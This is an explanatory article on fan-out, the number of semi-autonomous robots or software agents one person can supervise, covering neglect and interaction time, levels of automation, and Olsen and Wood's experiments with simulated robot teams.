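# Fan-out: how many robots or software agents one person can supervise

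## What does it mean for one person to supervise many robots?

Fan-out is the number of semi-autonomous robots that one person can supervise effectively at the same time. Researchers in human–robot interaction have tried to estimate it since the early 2000s, as ground robots and drones became able to do parts of a task on their own. The same question now arises for software agents, which are programs built on language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The early estimates depend on how long the person can leave a robot alone and how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

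When this work began, it usually took several people to operate one machine. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) note in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that the Predator and the Shadow, two drones then in wide military use, each needed a crew of two. According to *Teams*, a chapter of an online survey of human–robot interaction, one crew member typically navigates and controls the aircraft while the other manages the cameras, sensors and other payload. Operating a search-and-rescue robot on the ground also tends to take two or more people.

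Military planners wanted to invert the ratio of people to aircraft, mainly to get by with fewer people. A 2005 US Defense Department roadmap called for research into when a single pilot might control several aircraft. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, cite lower operating costs, extended human capabilities and a more effective system overall as reasons. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, have a more general aim. They want robots that do what people ask when people ask it, and that let a person get more done in an hour. They have little interest in robots that need nobody. Some researchers think that asking how many robots one person can supervise is ill-formed where robots mainly gather information, and others would rather ask how many people it takes to run a fixed number of robots well.

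### From driving to supervising

In teleoperation, a person drives a distant robot, doing all the steering and stopping, and the robot does little of use once the person looks away. In supervisory control, the person, whom researchers call the operator, intermittently instructs and monitors a machine that runs its own low-level control. The name comes from an analogy with a supervisor of staff, who gives general directions and leaves the details to others. For example, an operator might send a drone to a point on a map and then turn to something else while the autopilot keeps the drone steady and on course.

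*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) plots a robot's performance against the time since the operator last attended to it. The curve for a teleoperated robot starts high and drops almost vertically. The line for a fully autonomous robot is flat, since neglect makes no difference, but lower, because the autonomous robots of 2005 did less well than a robot with a person at the controls. Between these extremes, the curve slopes downward. Fan-out is interesting for these intermediate robots because someone driving a teleoperated robot has no attention left for a second, and a robot that gains nothing from attention hardly needs an operator.

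*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a car and a factory robot as examples of opposite extremes. A car is nearly always moving while its driver steers, but it can go only a very short time without steering, so nobody drives two cars at once. A factory robot does no work during its setup, which may take a day, but then runs for days or months.

### A robot, a target, trees and rocks

Olsen and Goodrich explain their measures with a toy world. A robot starts in the upper left corner of a map and must reach a target in the lower right, with trees and rocks in between. The operator gives it a compass direction and, optionally, a distance. The robot travels until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, then stops and waits. One possible route has three straight legs, so if all goes well, the operator gives a command at the start of each leg and is free in between. But the robot may drift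 left on the first leg and stop early against a tree. A faulty odometer may also cause it to run past the end of the leg into a dead end of trees and rocks, and the operator must then give more commands to get it out.

**Neglect time** is the expected time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Performance in the toy world is the speed of progress towards the target, so neglect time ends when the robot stops. On a perfect leg it equals the travelling time to the next turn. Real legs end sooner or later than planned, so the definition uses an expected time, which is an average over many legs. Neglect time depends on both the robot and its surroundings. A more cluttered map shortens it, but a larger map with thousands of trees and rocks leaves it unchanged if their density is the same. It also depends on the threshold, because an operator who wants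 high performance throughout has to come back sooner. A long neglect time is not always good, because a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, which makes the robot reach the target later.

**Neglect tolerance** is how well a robot keeps performing while the operator ignores it. Neglect time is the usual measure of this broader property. Giving a robot enough vision to find its way round a tree raises its neglect tolerance. Crandall and colleagues use the term somewhat differently, applying it to neglect time and interaction time as a pair.

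**Interaction time** is the expected time an operator needs to bring one robot back to good performance. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: reviewing the robots and picking one to help, recalling what that robot was doing and seeing what has gone wrong, working out a remedy, and entering the remedy as commands. Entering a command, such as a compass direction, is the smallest part. An operator with one robot has nothing to pick and little to recall, but an operator with several has to notice which robot has stopped and remember which target it was heading for before planning can start. Olsen and Wood therefore expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots.

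**Activity time** is the time a robot works effectively after a command, until it stops or gets a new one. On many legs it equals neglect time, but the two differ when the operator keeps watching the robot as it works. For example, an operator who distrusts the odometer may watch the robot for the whole first leg, ready to halt it at the turn. The robot is active throughout, but this frees none of the operator's attention for another robot. How much a robot's independence relieves the operator therefore depends partly on trust.

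With several robots and several targets on the map, the operator can instruct a second robot while the first travels, then a third, and return to the first at about the time it stops. **Fan-out** is the number of robots one operator can supervise effectively at once this way. Longer neglect times raise it, longer interaction times lower it, and the fan-out equation combines the two into an estimate. Robots that the operator nominally commands but that spend their time stuck at obstacles don't count as effectively supervised.

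### Three loops, one inside another

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe drone control as a set of nested loops, each a repeated cycle of checking the state of something and correcting it. The innermost loop, motion control, keeps the aircraft stable and in the air. The next loop is navigation, which involves following a route, reaching targets on time, and avoiding threats and no-fly zones. In the outermost loop, mission and payload management, someone reads the sensors and decides what the vehicle should do next. Alongside these loops, a person or a computer has to check from time to time that all the vehicle's systems are working properly.

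If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail as well. A drone that has lost stable flight cannot follow its route or carry out its mission. An operator who flies by hand must attend to the motion loop first and divide any remaining attention between navigation and the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators not following this order. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that one person can control several drones only if the innermost loop is fully automatic. The technology for that already existed in 2007, but habit was one obstacle, since some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" the vehicle.

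The toy robot fits the same scheme. It handles its own motion, and the operator does all the navigation by choosing the turning points. If the robot could find its own path through the trees, the operator would handle only the mission, which here means deciding which target each robot should visit.

### How much the machine decides

Each loop can be automated to varying degrees. A level of automation is how much of the deciding and acting the machine does, from none to all. It is usually measured on a ten-step scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues group the ten steps into six.

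| Step | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a selection | Chooses and acts |
| 4–5 | Suggests one option and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its own choice after a short delay | May veto before the delay runs out |
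| 7–10 | Chooses and acts without the operator | Has no part in the decision |

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design guide *Automation* (2003) restates the scale in plain words. In that version, the highest steps differ mainly in whether the user hears about an action afterwards. A designer can choose different steps for different loops in the same vehicle, such as step 10 for the motion loop and step 4 or 5 for the mission loop.

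The important boundary for fan-out is between steps 5 and 6. At step 5 the software needs the operator's approval before it acts, which is called management by consent. At step 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, which is called management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation in which an operator supervised four drones on a strike mission. At the highest setting, the software armed and fired the weapons itself whenever preset conditions held. Up to 30 seconds before each of these actions, a coloured box appeared in which the operator could veto it, so an operator who was too busy elsewhere to respond had in effect agreed.

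Under management by consent, every action waits for the operator's approval, so the operator can become a bottleneck as the number of vehicles grows. Management by exception, in which the system acts unless the operator vetoes it, removes most of that work but encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which used management by exception in the Iraq war and gave its operators roughly 15 seconds to veto. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Automation bias was not the only cause, since the displays were confusing and often wrong and the operators lacked training.

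Experiments have not settled which scheme is better. Ruff and colleagues, who gave people up to four simulated drones, found in one study that consent produced better performance and situation awareness, but a later study showed no difference. In another experiment, exception improved task scheduling. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues think exception can work well when time is short, as in shutting down a reactor close to criticality, but is dangerous in the uncertain conditions of military command. The FAA guidance is more cautious and recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action when uncertainty and risk are high.

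### One problem at a time

Three ideas from the study of human performance help describe the operator's own limits. The first is situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the toy world, an operator who sees that a robot has stopped has some situation awareness. An operator who understands that a tree is in the way has more, and one who also foresees that another robot is about to enter the dead end has full situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that operators can lose situation awareness when they have too much work, because tasks compete for their attention, or too little, because they become bored and complacent. Automating more of the job therefore doesn't guarantee that the operator will notice when a robot needs help.

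Utilisation, also called percent busy time, is the share of time the operator spends on tasks. Several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that performance gets markedly worse once utilisation passes about 70 per cent, so an operator with no idle time is probably already overloaded. Utilisation measures only how long the operator is busy, so ten minutes spent puzzling over one robot count the same as ten minutes of quick commands to many.

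People solve complex problems one at a time. An operator can switch quickly between two stranded robots but cannot plan both escapes at once, so problems that arrive together form a queue. A robot in the queue accumulates wait time, the time between needing the operator's attention and getting it. A robot also accumulates wait time when the operator is free but hasn't noticed that the robot has stopped.

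### Robots alike, tasks independent

The early models make two simplifying assumptions, which Crandall and Cummings (2007) state. One is that the robots are alike, or "homogeneous", so a single neglect time and a single interaction time describe every robot in the team. With a mixed team, the operator also has to adjust mentally to each robot's abilities when switching robots, which Olsen and Goodrich regard as a serious problem.

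The other assumption is that the robots' tasks are independent. For Crandall and colleagues, this means that no robot can do another's job and that one robot's performance does not depend on another's. This assumption easily fails in the toy world. If all the robots start in the same corner, they run into each other, and if there are only two targets, a third robot adds nothing, even if the operator has attention to spare. Fan-out in the original sense is an upper bound for teams that meet both assumptions. *Teams* calls it only a guideline for designers, too coarse, for example, to determine when a system should change its level of automation during a mission.

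## How is fan-out calculated from neglect time and interaction time?

The basic calculation uses a single robot's interaction time (IT) and neglect time (NT). Suppose the robot in the toy world drives at one metre per second and a typical leg is 40 metres long, so NT is 40 seconds. If the operator needs 10 seconds to see where the robot has stopped and send it off again, IT is 10 seconds and the full cycle takes 50 seconds.

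Olsen and Goodrich call the share of the cycle that goes on interaction the **robot attention demand**:

robot attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

For the toy robot, the demand is 10/50, or 20 per cent. For a car, NT is so short that the demand is close to 100 per cent. Olsen and Goodrich use "interaction effort" instead of interaction time in the formula because most of the operator's work is mental and can't be timed.

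**Free time** is 1 minus the attention demand, here 80 per cent. The operator can spend it on a different job, such as counting the birds nesting along the route, or on more robots of the same kind. If each robot takes a fifth of the operator's time, five robots take all of it, so fan-out is 1 divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Crandall and colleagues reach the same formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. While the first robot drives for 40 seconds, the operator can deal with four others at 10 seconds each. The "plus one" in the formula counts the first robot. Fractions round down, so if NT were 35 seconds, the formula would give 4.5 and the operator could manage four robots.

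When both times are fractions of their total, fan-out is 1/IT. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo give the example of someone who spends one hour out of ten on a robot and neglects it for the other nine. IT is then 0.1, NT is 0.9, and fan-out is ten. They acknowledge that this assumes an ideal operator, who leaves the robot exactly when it is performing well enough and returns exactly when its performance drops too low, whereas real operators linger or get distracted.

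An operator with as many robots as the formula allows has no free time. Utilisation is the number of robots times the attention demand of each, so at the calculated fan-out it is always 100 per cent. The studies that put the limit for good performance at about 70 per cent imply that one person could supervise only three toy robots, at 60 per cent utilisation, instead of five. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses nearly the same calculation to estimate the load from ten robots collecting training data at once. On a test-tube task, one robot needed 42 seconds of human intervention in a 1,365-second run, so ten would keep one person busy for 30.8 per cent of the time. This figure is an average, so it does not limit how many robots need help at the same moment or how long they wait.

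### Does the robot work during the interaction?

The toy robot stands still while the operator thinks. A car keeps moving while the driver steers. Olsen and Wood allow for this difference by using activity time, AT, in place of neglect time:

fan-out = AT / IT, where AT = O × IT + NT

O, for overlap, is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. Substituting the expression for AT into the first formula gives

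fan-out = O + NT/IT

When O is 1, as it nearly is for a car, this is Olsen and Goodrich's formula. When O is 0, as for a factory robot that does nothing during its setup, the result is NT/IT, which is one robot fewer. For the toy robot, the result is five when O is 1 and four when O is 0.

Both formulas are right, because they count different things. Olsen and Goodrich's, NT/IT + 1, gives the size of the team, and Olsen and Wood's, AT/IT, gives the average number of robots at work. With five toy robots in rotation, one is always standing still while the operator attends to it, so on average four are moving. The difference hardly matters for a factory robot that runs for two months after a day's setup, but it matters a great deal when robots need constant help. AT/IT can fall below one, which is impossible for NT/IT + 1. In one of Olsen and Wood's tests, with fast and unintelligent robots,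 measured fan-out fell to 0.89 because people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

Researchers still use activity time and interaction time to estimate how many drones one person can control, as Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) note in *FleetScape*, a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drones that inspect buildings.

### The curves behind the two times

Two curves show how NT and IT, treated so far as fixed numbers, depend on the minimum performance chosen for the robot.

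One is the decay curve described earlier, which Crandall and colleagues call the neglect impact curve. The other, the interface efficiency curve, plots performance against the time since the operator turned back to the robot. It usually starts flat or falls, because the operator has to find out what the robot is doing, and then it climbs. With a joystick, the climb is steep once the operator knows the situation. A bad display prolongs the flat part. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, give the extreme example of a display that describes nearby obstacles in text, so the operator must read the description and picture the scene before planning. Both curves, like neglect time, depend on the surroundings.

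The curves form a sawtooth when placed end to end, with performance climbing while the operator attends to the robot and decaying while the operator is away. The designer then draws a horizontal line at the lowest acceptable performance. The operator must return a little before performance decays to this line, because it keeps falling while the operator works out what has happened. The line therefore determines the length of each absence, NT, and the length of each visit, IT. Crandall and colleagues call the pair (NT, IT) the robot's neglect tolerance, because neither number alone determines how the robot will fit into a busy person's day. In the earlier paper by Crandall and Goodrich, the term meant only the decay curve.

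A made-up example shows the effect of moving the performance threshold. Suppose a robot is working at 90 per cent of its capacity when the operator leaves, then loses one percentage point per second. When the operator returns, they spend the first four seconds getting oriented while the robot's performance keeps falling. After that, it rises by five points per second.

| Lowest acceptable performance | NT | IT | Fan-out (NT/IT + 1) | Average performance of each robot |
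|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26 s | 10 s | 3.6 | 75% |
| 30% | 56 s | 16 s | 4.5 | 60% |

Halving the performance threshold more than doubles the neglect time, but fan-out rises only from 3.6 to 4.5 because a robot in worse trouble takes longer to put right. Rounded down to whole robots, the operator can supervise four instead of three, but each robot's output falls from 75 to 60, so total output barely changes, from 225 to 240. A fan-out figure is therefore hard to interpret without its performance threshold, and a designer can inflate it by accepting worse work.

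The operator can't see the curve and has to guess when to return. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore split neglect time into how long a robot can manage by itself and how long a person thinks it can. An operator who trusts the toy robot for only 20 of its 40 seconds comes back too early, so fan-out is 20/10 + 1 = 3 instead of 5. On this account, the robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and the less accurate people's estimates are, the further their fan-out falls below it. Perkins and colleagues also found in their own study that the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out.

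### Teams of unlike robots

A mixed team has no single NT or IT to divide. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, add up the attention demands of all the robots and require that the total not exceed 1, since the operator can interact with only one robot at a time. This is certainly necessary. It isn't sufficient, and two years later Crandall and colleagues used a stricter condition, under which each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to interact with all the others:

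for every robot, NT ≥ the sum of the other robots' ITs

If the robots are identical, both conditions reduce to NT/IT + 1. They come apart in a team such as this one:

| Robot | IT | NT | Attention demand | Time the other two need | Does it fit into NT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 15 s | 40% | 20 s | No |
| B | 10 s | 15 s | 40% | 20 s | No |
| C | 10 s | 100 s | 9% | 20 s | Yes |

The total demand is about 89 per cent, but the operator's spare time comes in pieces too short for C. With A and B alone, the operator spends 10 seconds on each and then has 5 seconds before A is due again. C needs 10 uninterrupted seconds. Whatever the order of visits, when the operator turns to C, either A or B has already gone 10 seconds without attention while the operator dealt with the other. The visit to C extends this to 20 seconds, which is 5 seconds more than the robot tolerates.

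Robot C causes the problem even though it demands little attention. Making C more independent would make the lapses rarer but wouldn't prevent them. Shortening each interaction with C to 5 seconds would make the team feasible, because A and B would then have to wait only 15 seconds. The designer could also accept a lower standard from A and B in exchange for longer neglect times. Crandall and colleagues choose the combination of such thresholds that gives the highest total performance while still passing the test.

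The stricter condition can also rule out a team that one person could serve. For example, a team of one robot like A and two like C fails because A's neglect time of 15 seconds is shorter than the 20 seconds the other two need together. But the operator could return to A after each visit to one of the others, and no robot would wait longer than its neglect time. The condition is correct for an operator who visits the robots in strict rotation. With a better order, the limit lies between the two tests. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* likewise found that the scheduling method affected how many robots a person could manage, and that the maximum was never below the fan-out estimate, which describes an ideal average case.

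### Why interaction time grows with the team

All these formulas treat IT as a property of one robot, but part of it depends on how many other robots the person is supervising. Olsen and Goodrich examine each of its four parts for this dependence.

The operator first has to select a robot. Olsen and Goodrich expect the search time to grow with the number of robots or with its logarithm, and finding the best robot to help may take longer. Software can choose instead, but not always well. If it shows each robot in turn, the operator may miss a brief event, as a security guard may miss a quick intruder when the screen cycles through the cameras. If it ranks the robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list.

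Next the operator must regain the context: what the robot was doing and what surrounds it. A camera on the front of a robot shows what lies ahead, so the operator must remember or look up what is beside and behind it. A display that keeps this information in view saves time. Automatic selection does not remove the problem and may make it worse, because the operator hasn't seen why this robot needs help. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining context is probably the largest contributor to an upper limit on fan-out, whatever the robots can do.

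The difficulty of planning what the robot should do depends very little on the size of the team. Planning gets harder as the task gets harder, and sometimes as the robot gets more sophisticated, because the operator must predict how a more complicated robot will carry out an instruction. The interface can help by proposing a route, but a bad proposal distracts the operator.

Finally, the operator expresses the plan as a command, which takes mostly mental effort. For example, an operator who wants the robot to go behind the rocks has to convert that goal into a compass heading and a distance. Olsen and Goodrich would prefer the interface to do this conversion.

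Selection and context switching take longer in a bigger team, so fan-out appears on both sides of its own equation. If the toy robot's interaction time is 10 seconds when it is alone and each additional robot adds one second, an operator with an NT of 40 seconds can handle four robots instead of five, because three others at 13 seconds each take 39 seconds, but four at 14 would take 56. If NT rises to 400 seconds, the simple formula gives 41 robots, but the growing interaction time limits the operator to 16, because fifteen others at 25 seconds each take 375 seconds, and sixteen at 26 would take 416. Under this assumption, fan-out grows roughly with the square root of neglect time, so each added second of neglect time adds fewer robots unless the interface improves too.

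Designing a robot to have a longer NT can also lengthen its IT. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts orders as statements in formal logic. It might work through a long task without help, but writing the orders would take so long that its attention demand would rise. They see the same thing in laboratories, where an "autonomous" robot runs by itself for a while and then its builders spend far longer reprogramming it. If reprogramming counts as interaction, as they think it should, the robot needs a great deal of attention.

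### More robots, the same output

People deal with these problems one at a time, so an operator can complete at most 1/IT interactions per unit of time. If each interaction takes 10 seconds, that is six a minute. In a simplified example, five robots that each run on a 50-second cycle need exactly six interactions a minute. If the team grows to ten, the operator still completes only six. Each robot then gets attention every 100 seconds and spends 50 of them waiting. On average, four robots are moving, the same as in the team of five. If interaction time grows with the team, the larger team does worse. Beyond the fan-out limit, output rises only if interactions become shorter or each one leads to more useful work.

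The same bound explains why slowing the robots down doesn't increase the total distance they cover. Each command moves a toy robot 40 metres, so six commands a minute produce 240 metres of travel a minute. At half the speed, NT doubles to 80 seconds and fan-out rises from five to nine. But the operator still gives six commands a minute, and each still moves a robot 40 metres, so nine robots now cover the same 240 metres a minute that five did before. Slower robots can be better for some tasks, such as studying the trees and rocks they pass.

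In Olsen and Wood's tests, a team of robots with a higher fan-out got less done. They varied the speed of simulated robots that could bounce off obstacles. Fan-out was 4.44 at the slowest setting, speed 3, and only 1.62 at speed 15. Fan-out in these tests was the average number of robots in motion, so multiplying it by speed gives the total distance the team covered per unit of time. That was about 13 units for the slow team and 24 for the fast team.

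Sometimes the aim is to keep the operator fully busy. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a fleet of robot arms that carry out parts of a task by themselves and then queue for a person to demonstrate the rest. The fleet must be large enough that a person finishing with one arm always finds another waiting. Its minimum size is one plus the ratio of the person's rate of work to a single arm's. Since those rates are 1/IT and 1/NT, the minimum is again NT/IT + 1. For identical robots with steady timings, this is both the largest team in which no robot has to wait and the smallest in which the operator never has to. A person who takes breaks needs fewer arms, because the queue fills up during the breaks. With the toy robot's times, an operator who works 75 per cent of the time needs four arms instead of five.

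## How are these times measured, and does the equation hold?

To measure neglect time, Olsen and Goodrich suggest putting a robot at a random place in its environment, giving it a random goal, and timing how long it makes progress before it arrives or gets stuck. The neglect time is the average over many trials. No operator takes part, so the result depends only on the robot and its environment.

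When Olsen and Wood tried this, the neglect times were far too long to fit the fan-out equation, and videotapes of people at work showed why. On the first leg of the toy map, a robot could run unattended until it reached the dead end of trees and rocks, but an operator who saw the dead end on the map would redirect the robot early. Operators also doubted that the robots could get around small obstacles, so they set nearby goals that they thought the robots could reach, which made the runs shorter. The method also didn't measure how much activity and interaction overlapped.

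Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which a computer can log during ordinary use and average over all the robots in a run. The new measure fitted the equation better, but it no longer depends on the robot alone, because an operator who distrusts the robots interrupts them sooner.

Analysing the log also requires a rule for recognising progress. Olsen and Wood's simulated robots got closer to their goals whenever they moved, so every moving robot counted as active. A robot able to back away from an obstacle would require a subtler rule. Olsen and Goodrich point out that even distance to the target can mislead, since a robot may be approaching its target quickly while driving into a dead end.

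The review *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) lists several interpretations of neglect tolerance in the literature, including the time a machine runs without intervention, the time it sits idle and the time it needs to catch up. Neglect times from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

### Counting the robots that move

The most direct way to measure fan-out is to give people more and more robots until the team stops getting more done. Olsen and Wood call the point where the curve flattens the fan-out plateau. Finding it takes a lot of testing. If the plateau might lie anywhere between four and twelve robots, researchers have to test each team size with many people, and a realistic task takes from 20 minutes to several hours. Some tasks may have no plateau. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a large online study in which people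 steered swarms of simple simulated robots, found some tasks like this.

Olsen and Wood's easier method is to give a person many more robots than anyone could use, and to count the active ones at regular intervals. The average count is the measured fan-out. The surplus robots distract the person, so the figure is only an estimate, but Olsen and Wood think it is good enough for comparing designs.

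Nobody can time an interaction directly, so Olsen and Wood divide activity time by measured fan-out. They call the result **interaction effort** and treat it as an index for comparing interfaces, without claiming it is an exact time.

### Four competitions

If interaction effort depends on the interface, robots of very different ability should require the same interaction effort when people control them through the same interface. The test of the equation checks this prediction.

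The task was to search a simulated maze until robots had touched all the targets. The operator directed each robot by dragging a small square to its destination. "Simple" robots headed straight for the square and stopped at the first obstacle. "Bounce" robots bounced off obstacles and kept going as long as they could get closer to the square. "Plan" robots detected obstacles within a certain radius and computed a route around them.

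Early trials went badly because all the robots started in one corner, and the edge of the explored area had room for only a few of them. This is **task saturation**, in which the task, rather than the operator, limits how many robots can usefully work. Spreading the robots round the edge of the maze relieved the crowding. Steering robots to visible targets was also too small a job to occupy many of them, so Olsen and Wood hid the parts of the maze that no robot had visited.

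The other problem was motivation. Some of the paid volunteers just waited for the time to run out, and the videotapes showed that they could easily have handled more robots. Olsen and Wood then put eight people in a room and had them race for cash prizes, which produced much higher and more uniform fan-out.

In the first competition, each of the eight people ran eight races, each with 18 robots and ten targets. The second was the same, except that the mazes had fewer obstacles.

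| Obstacle density | Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out rose steeply with the robots' ability, and more steeply with fewer obstacles, while interaction effort stayed near 3. The differences in effort between robot types were not statistically significant in either competition.

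The third competition repeated the first on a smaller display, 800 by 600 pixels instead of 1600 by 1200, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze. Interaction effort rose by 25 per cent for the bounce robots and 26 per cent for the plan robots, as expected with a worse interface. For the simple robots it rose by 46 per cent, to 4.48, well above the other two. This broke the pattern, since all three types still shared one interface.

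Olsen and Wood explain this by saying that the work had changed. Fan-out for the simple robots had dropped to 1.12, so people mostly worked with a single robot, entering commands with little planning. With the other types, they planned more and entered fewer commands.

The fourth competition was the speed test described earlier, in which Olsen and Wood changed how soon a robot meets an obstacle without changing its intelligence or the interface. The simple robots again departed from the pattern when fan-out was very low. At the highest speed they tried with these robots, where fan-out was below one, interaction effort was 3.67, compared with about 3.1 at lower speeds. For the bounce robots it drifted downwards:

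| Speed of bounce robots | Fan-out | Activity time | Reported interaction effort | Mean activity time ÷ mean fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.44 | 13.54 | 3.51 | 3.05 |
| 6 | 3.11 | 9.60 | 3.10 | 3.09 |
| 9 | 1.97 | 5.76 | 2.94 | 2.92 |
| 12 | 1.82 | 4.42 | 2.51 | 2.43 |
| 15 | 1.62 | 4.04 | 2.53 | 2.49 |

Olsen and Wood take the drift as a sign that people with fewer active robots spend less time monitoring and switching between them, which fits their expectation that interaction time grows with team size. But the evidence is weaker than the reported column suggests. Dividing the two means directly, as in the last column, gives no decline between speeds 3 and 6 and only a small one up to speed 9. The columns probably differ because Olsen and Wood calculated the ratio for each run and then averaged the ratios. Both columns show lower effort at the two highest speeds.

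### An equation that could hardly fail

Suppose a run lasts 600 seconds and the operator gives 200 commands, each of which keeps a robot active for 15 seconds on average. Together the robots are active for 200 × 15 = 3,000 seconds, so on average 3,000/600 = 5 of them are moving. Measured fan-out is 5, and interaction effort is 15/5 = 3 seconds. The operator also gave one command every 600/200 = 3 seconds, and the match is no coincidence. Every period of activity begins with a command, so

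average number of active robots = commands per second × mean activity time

and therefore

activity time / fan-out = mean time between commands

This relation is known in queueing theory as Little's law. Apart from small errors at the start and end of a run, it holds whatever the operator does, and would hold even if a program gave commands at random. The fan-out equation, as Olsen and Wood measured it, is therefore close to an accounting identity, and no experiment of this design could have refuted it.

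In the competitions, a command to a plan robot lasted more than three times as long as a command to a simple one in the denser mazes, and almost five times as long in the sparser mazes. Yet people gave commands at nearly the same rate throughout. The rate would have fallen if they had spent longer planning each command for a more capable robot, or had run out of robots that needed help. The steady rate suggests that the operator's pace was the bottleneck, and that better robots raised fan-out by getting more work out of each command.

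It is less clear how steady the rate was. Each competition had only eight people, too few for a non-significant difference to show that two values are equal. In the sparser mazes, interaction effort was 26 per cent higher for bounce robots than for plan robots, which Olsen and Wood treat as no difference. Yet the scrolling display raised effort by about the same amount for those two types, and they treat that increase as evidence of a worse interface.

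The time between commands equals interaction time only if the operator is constantly busy. A volunteer who daydreams for ten seconds after a command adds ten seconds to the interval and makes the interface look worse than it is, which is why the races mattered. Task saturation has the same effect. In 18 runs with plan robots, the number of active robots rose at the start, as people got them moving, then fell as the robots found the targets and less of the maze remained to search. With less work left, operators have fewer commands to give, so the interval lengthens even though the interface hasn't changed.

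An operator who distrusts a robot and keeps correcting it gives frequent commands, each with a short activity time, so fan-out may be low while interaction effort looks normal. A distrustful operator who watches without intervening lengthens the interval instead. Olsen and Wood acknowledge that their own setting made the robots easier to trust, because simulated robots never crash or fall into holes.

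### Giving the operator something else to do

A stronger test would measure the two times separately and use them to predict what happens with a team. Researchers can do this with a secondary task, which takes up whatever attention the robot leaves free. Olsen and Goodrich suggest mental arithmetic, reading email or a made-up phone conversation. In principle, the neglect time and the share of free time together give the interaction time. But a score on arithmetic problems isn't a percentage of free time, so in practice the method mainly shows which of two designs needs less attention.

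In *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, Crandall (2003) tried this with four people. They drove a real robot around a floor of a university building with a joystick while answering arithmetic problems. In one condition, the robot adjusted the joystick command to avoid obstacles that its sonar detected. With this help, people spent 57 per cent of the time on arithmetic, compared with 38 per cent when they steered unaided, and they finished the course faster. Both percentages overstate how long people ignored the robot, because they count all the time that an unanswered problem was on the screen, and people could keep steering during that time.

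Some researchers convert such measurements into a fan-out figure. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of remote search and rescue with puzzles as the secondary task, gives a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. These correspond to attention demands of about 43 and 60 per cent. The conversion assumes that interaction time stays the same when the operator has more robots.

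Crandall and colleagues used secondary tasks differently, to control how long people neglected a robot. Forty students with no experience of the robots guided simulated ones through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. They could attend to a robot for as long as they liked. When they clicked a button to leave it, the computer locked them out for a random time, up to 30 or 60 seconds depending on the control scheme, and gave them a second robot or arithmetic problems. Meanwhile, the computer recorded how fast the robot was shortening its route to the goal, as a fraction of its top speed.

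Locking the operator out for many different lengths of time provides data for the decay curve, and the visits that follow provide data for the recovery curve. The lockout also removes much of the effect of trust on neglect time, because a nervous operator can't come back early. Trust still affects interaction time, since the operator decides when to leave.

The students used three control schemes. They steered with a joystick, told the robot what to do at the next intersection, or placed a series of waypoints on a map. After 30 seconds of neglect in a moderately complex maze, a robot with waypoints was still working at about 40 per cent of capacity, while robots under the other two schemes had dropped to about zero. Complexity reduced performance most under the turn-by-turn scheme. Crandall's thesis reports that performance under this scheme fell from 0.6 to 0.15 over 30 seconds in simple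 mazes, but from about 0.42 to nearly zero in about 12 seconds in complex ones. Visits were also longer in complex mazes because the robots carried out commands badly and people stayed to watch them, but the extra attention didn't restore performance.

Forty people is a lot for a designer who only wants to compare two interfaces, so Crandall recalculated the curves from three people per scheme, drawn at random from the same sessions, and repeated this with a second draw. The results were usually within 0.2 of the full curves. That is a wide margin when even the joystick scheme peaked at only 0.5 to 0.6, but the recalculated curves still showed the main differences between the schemes.

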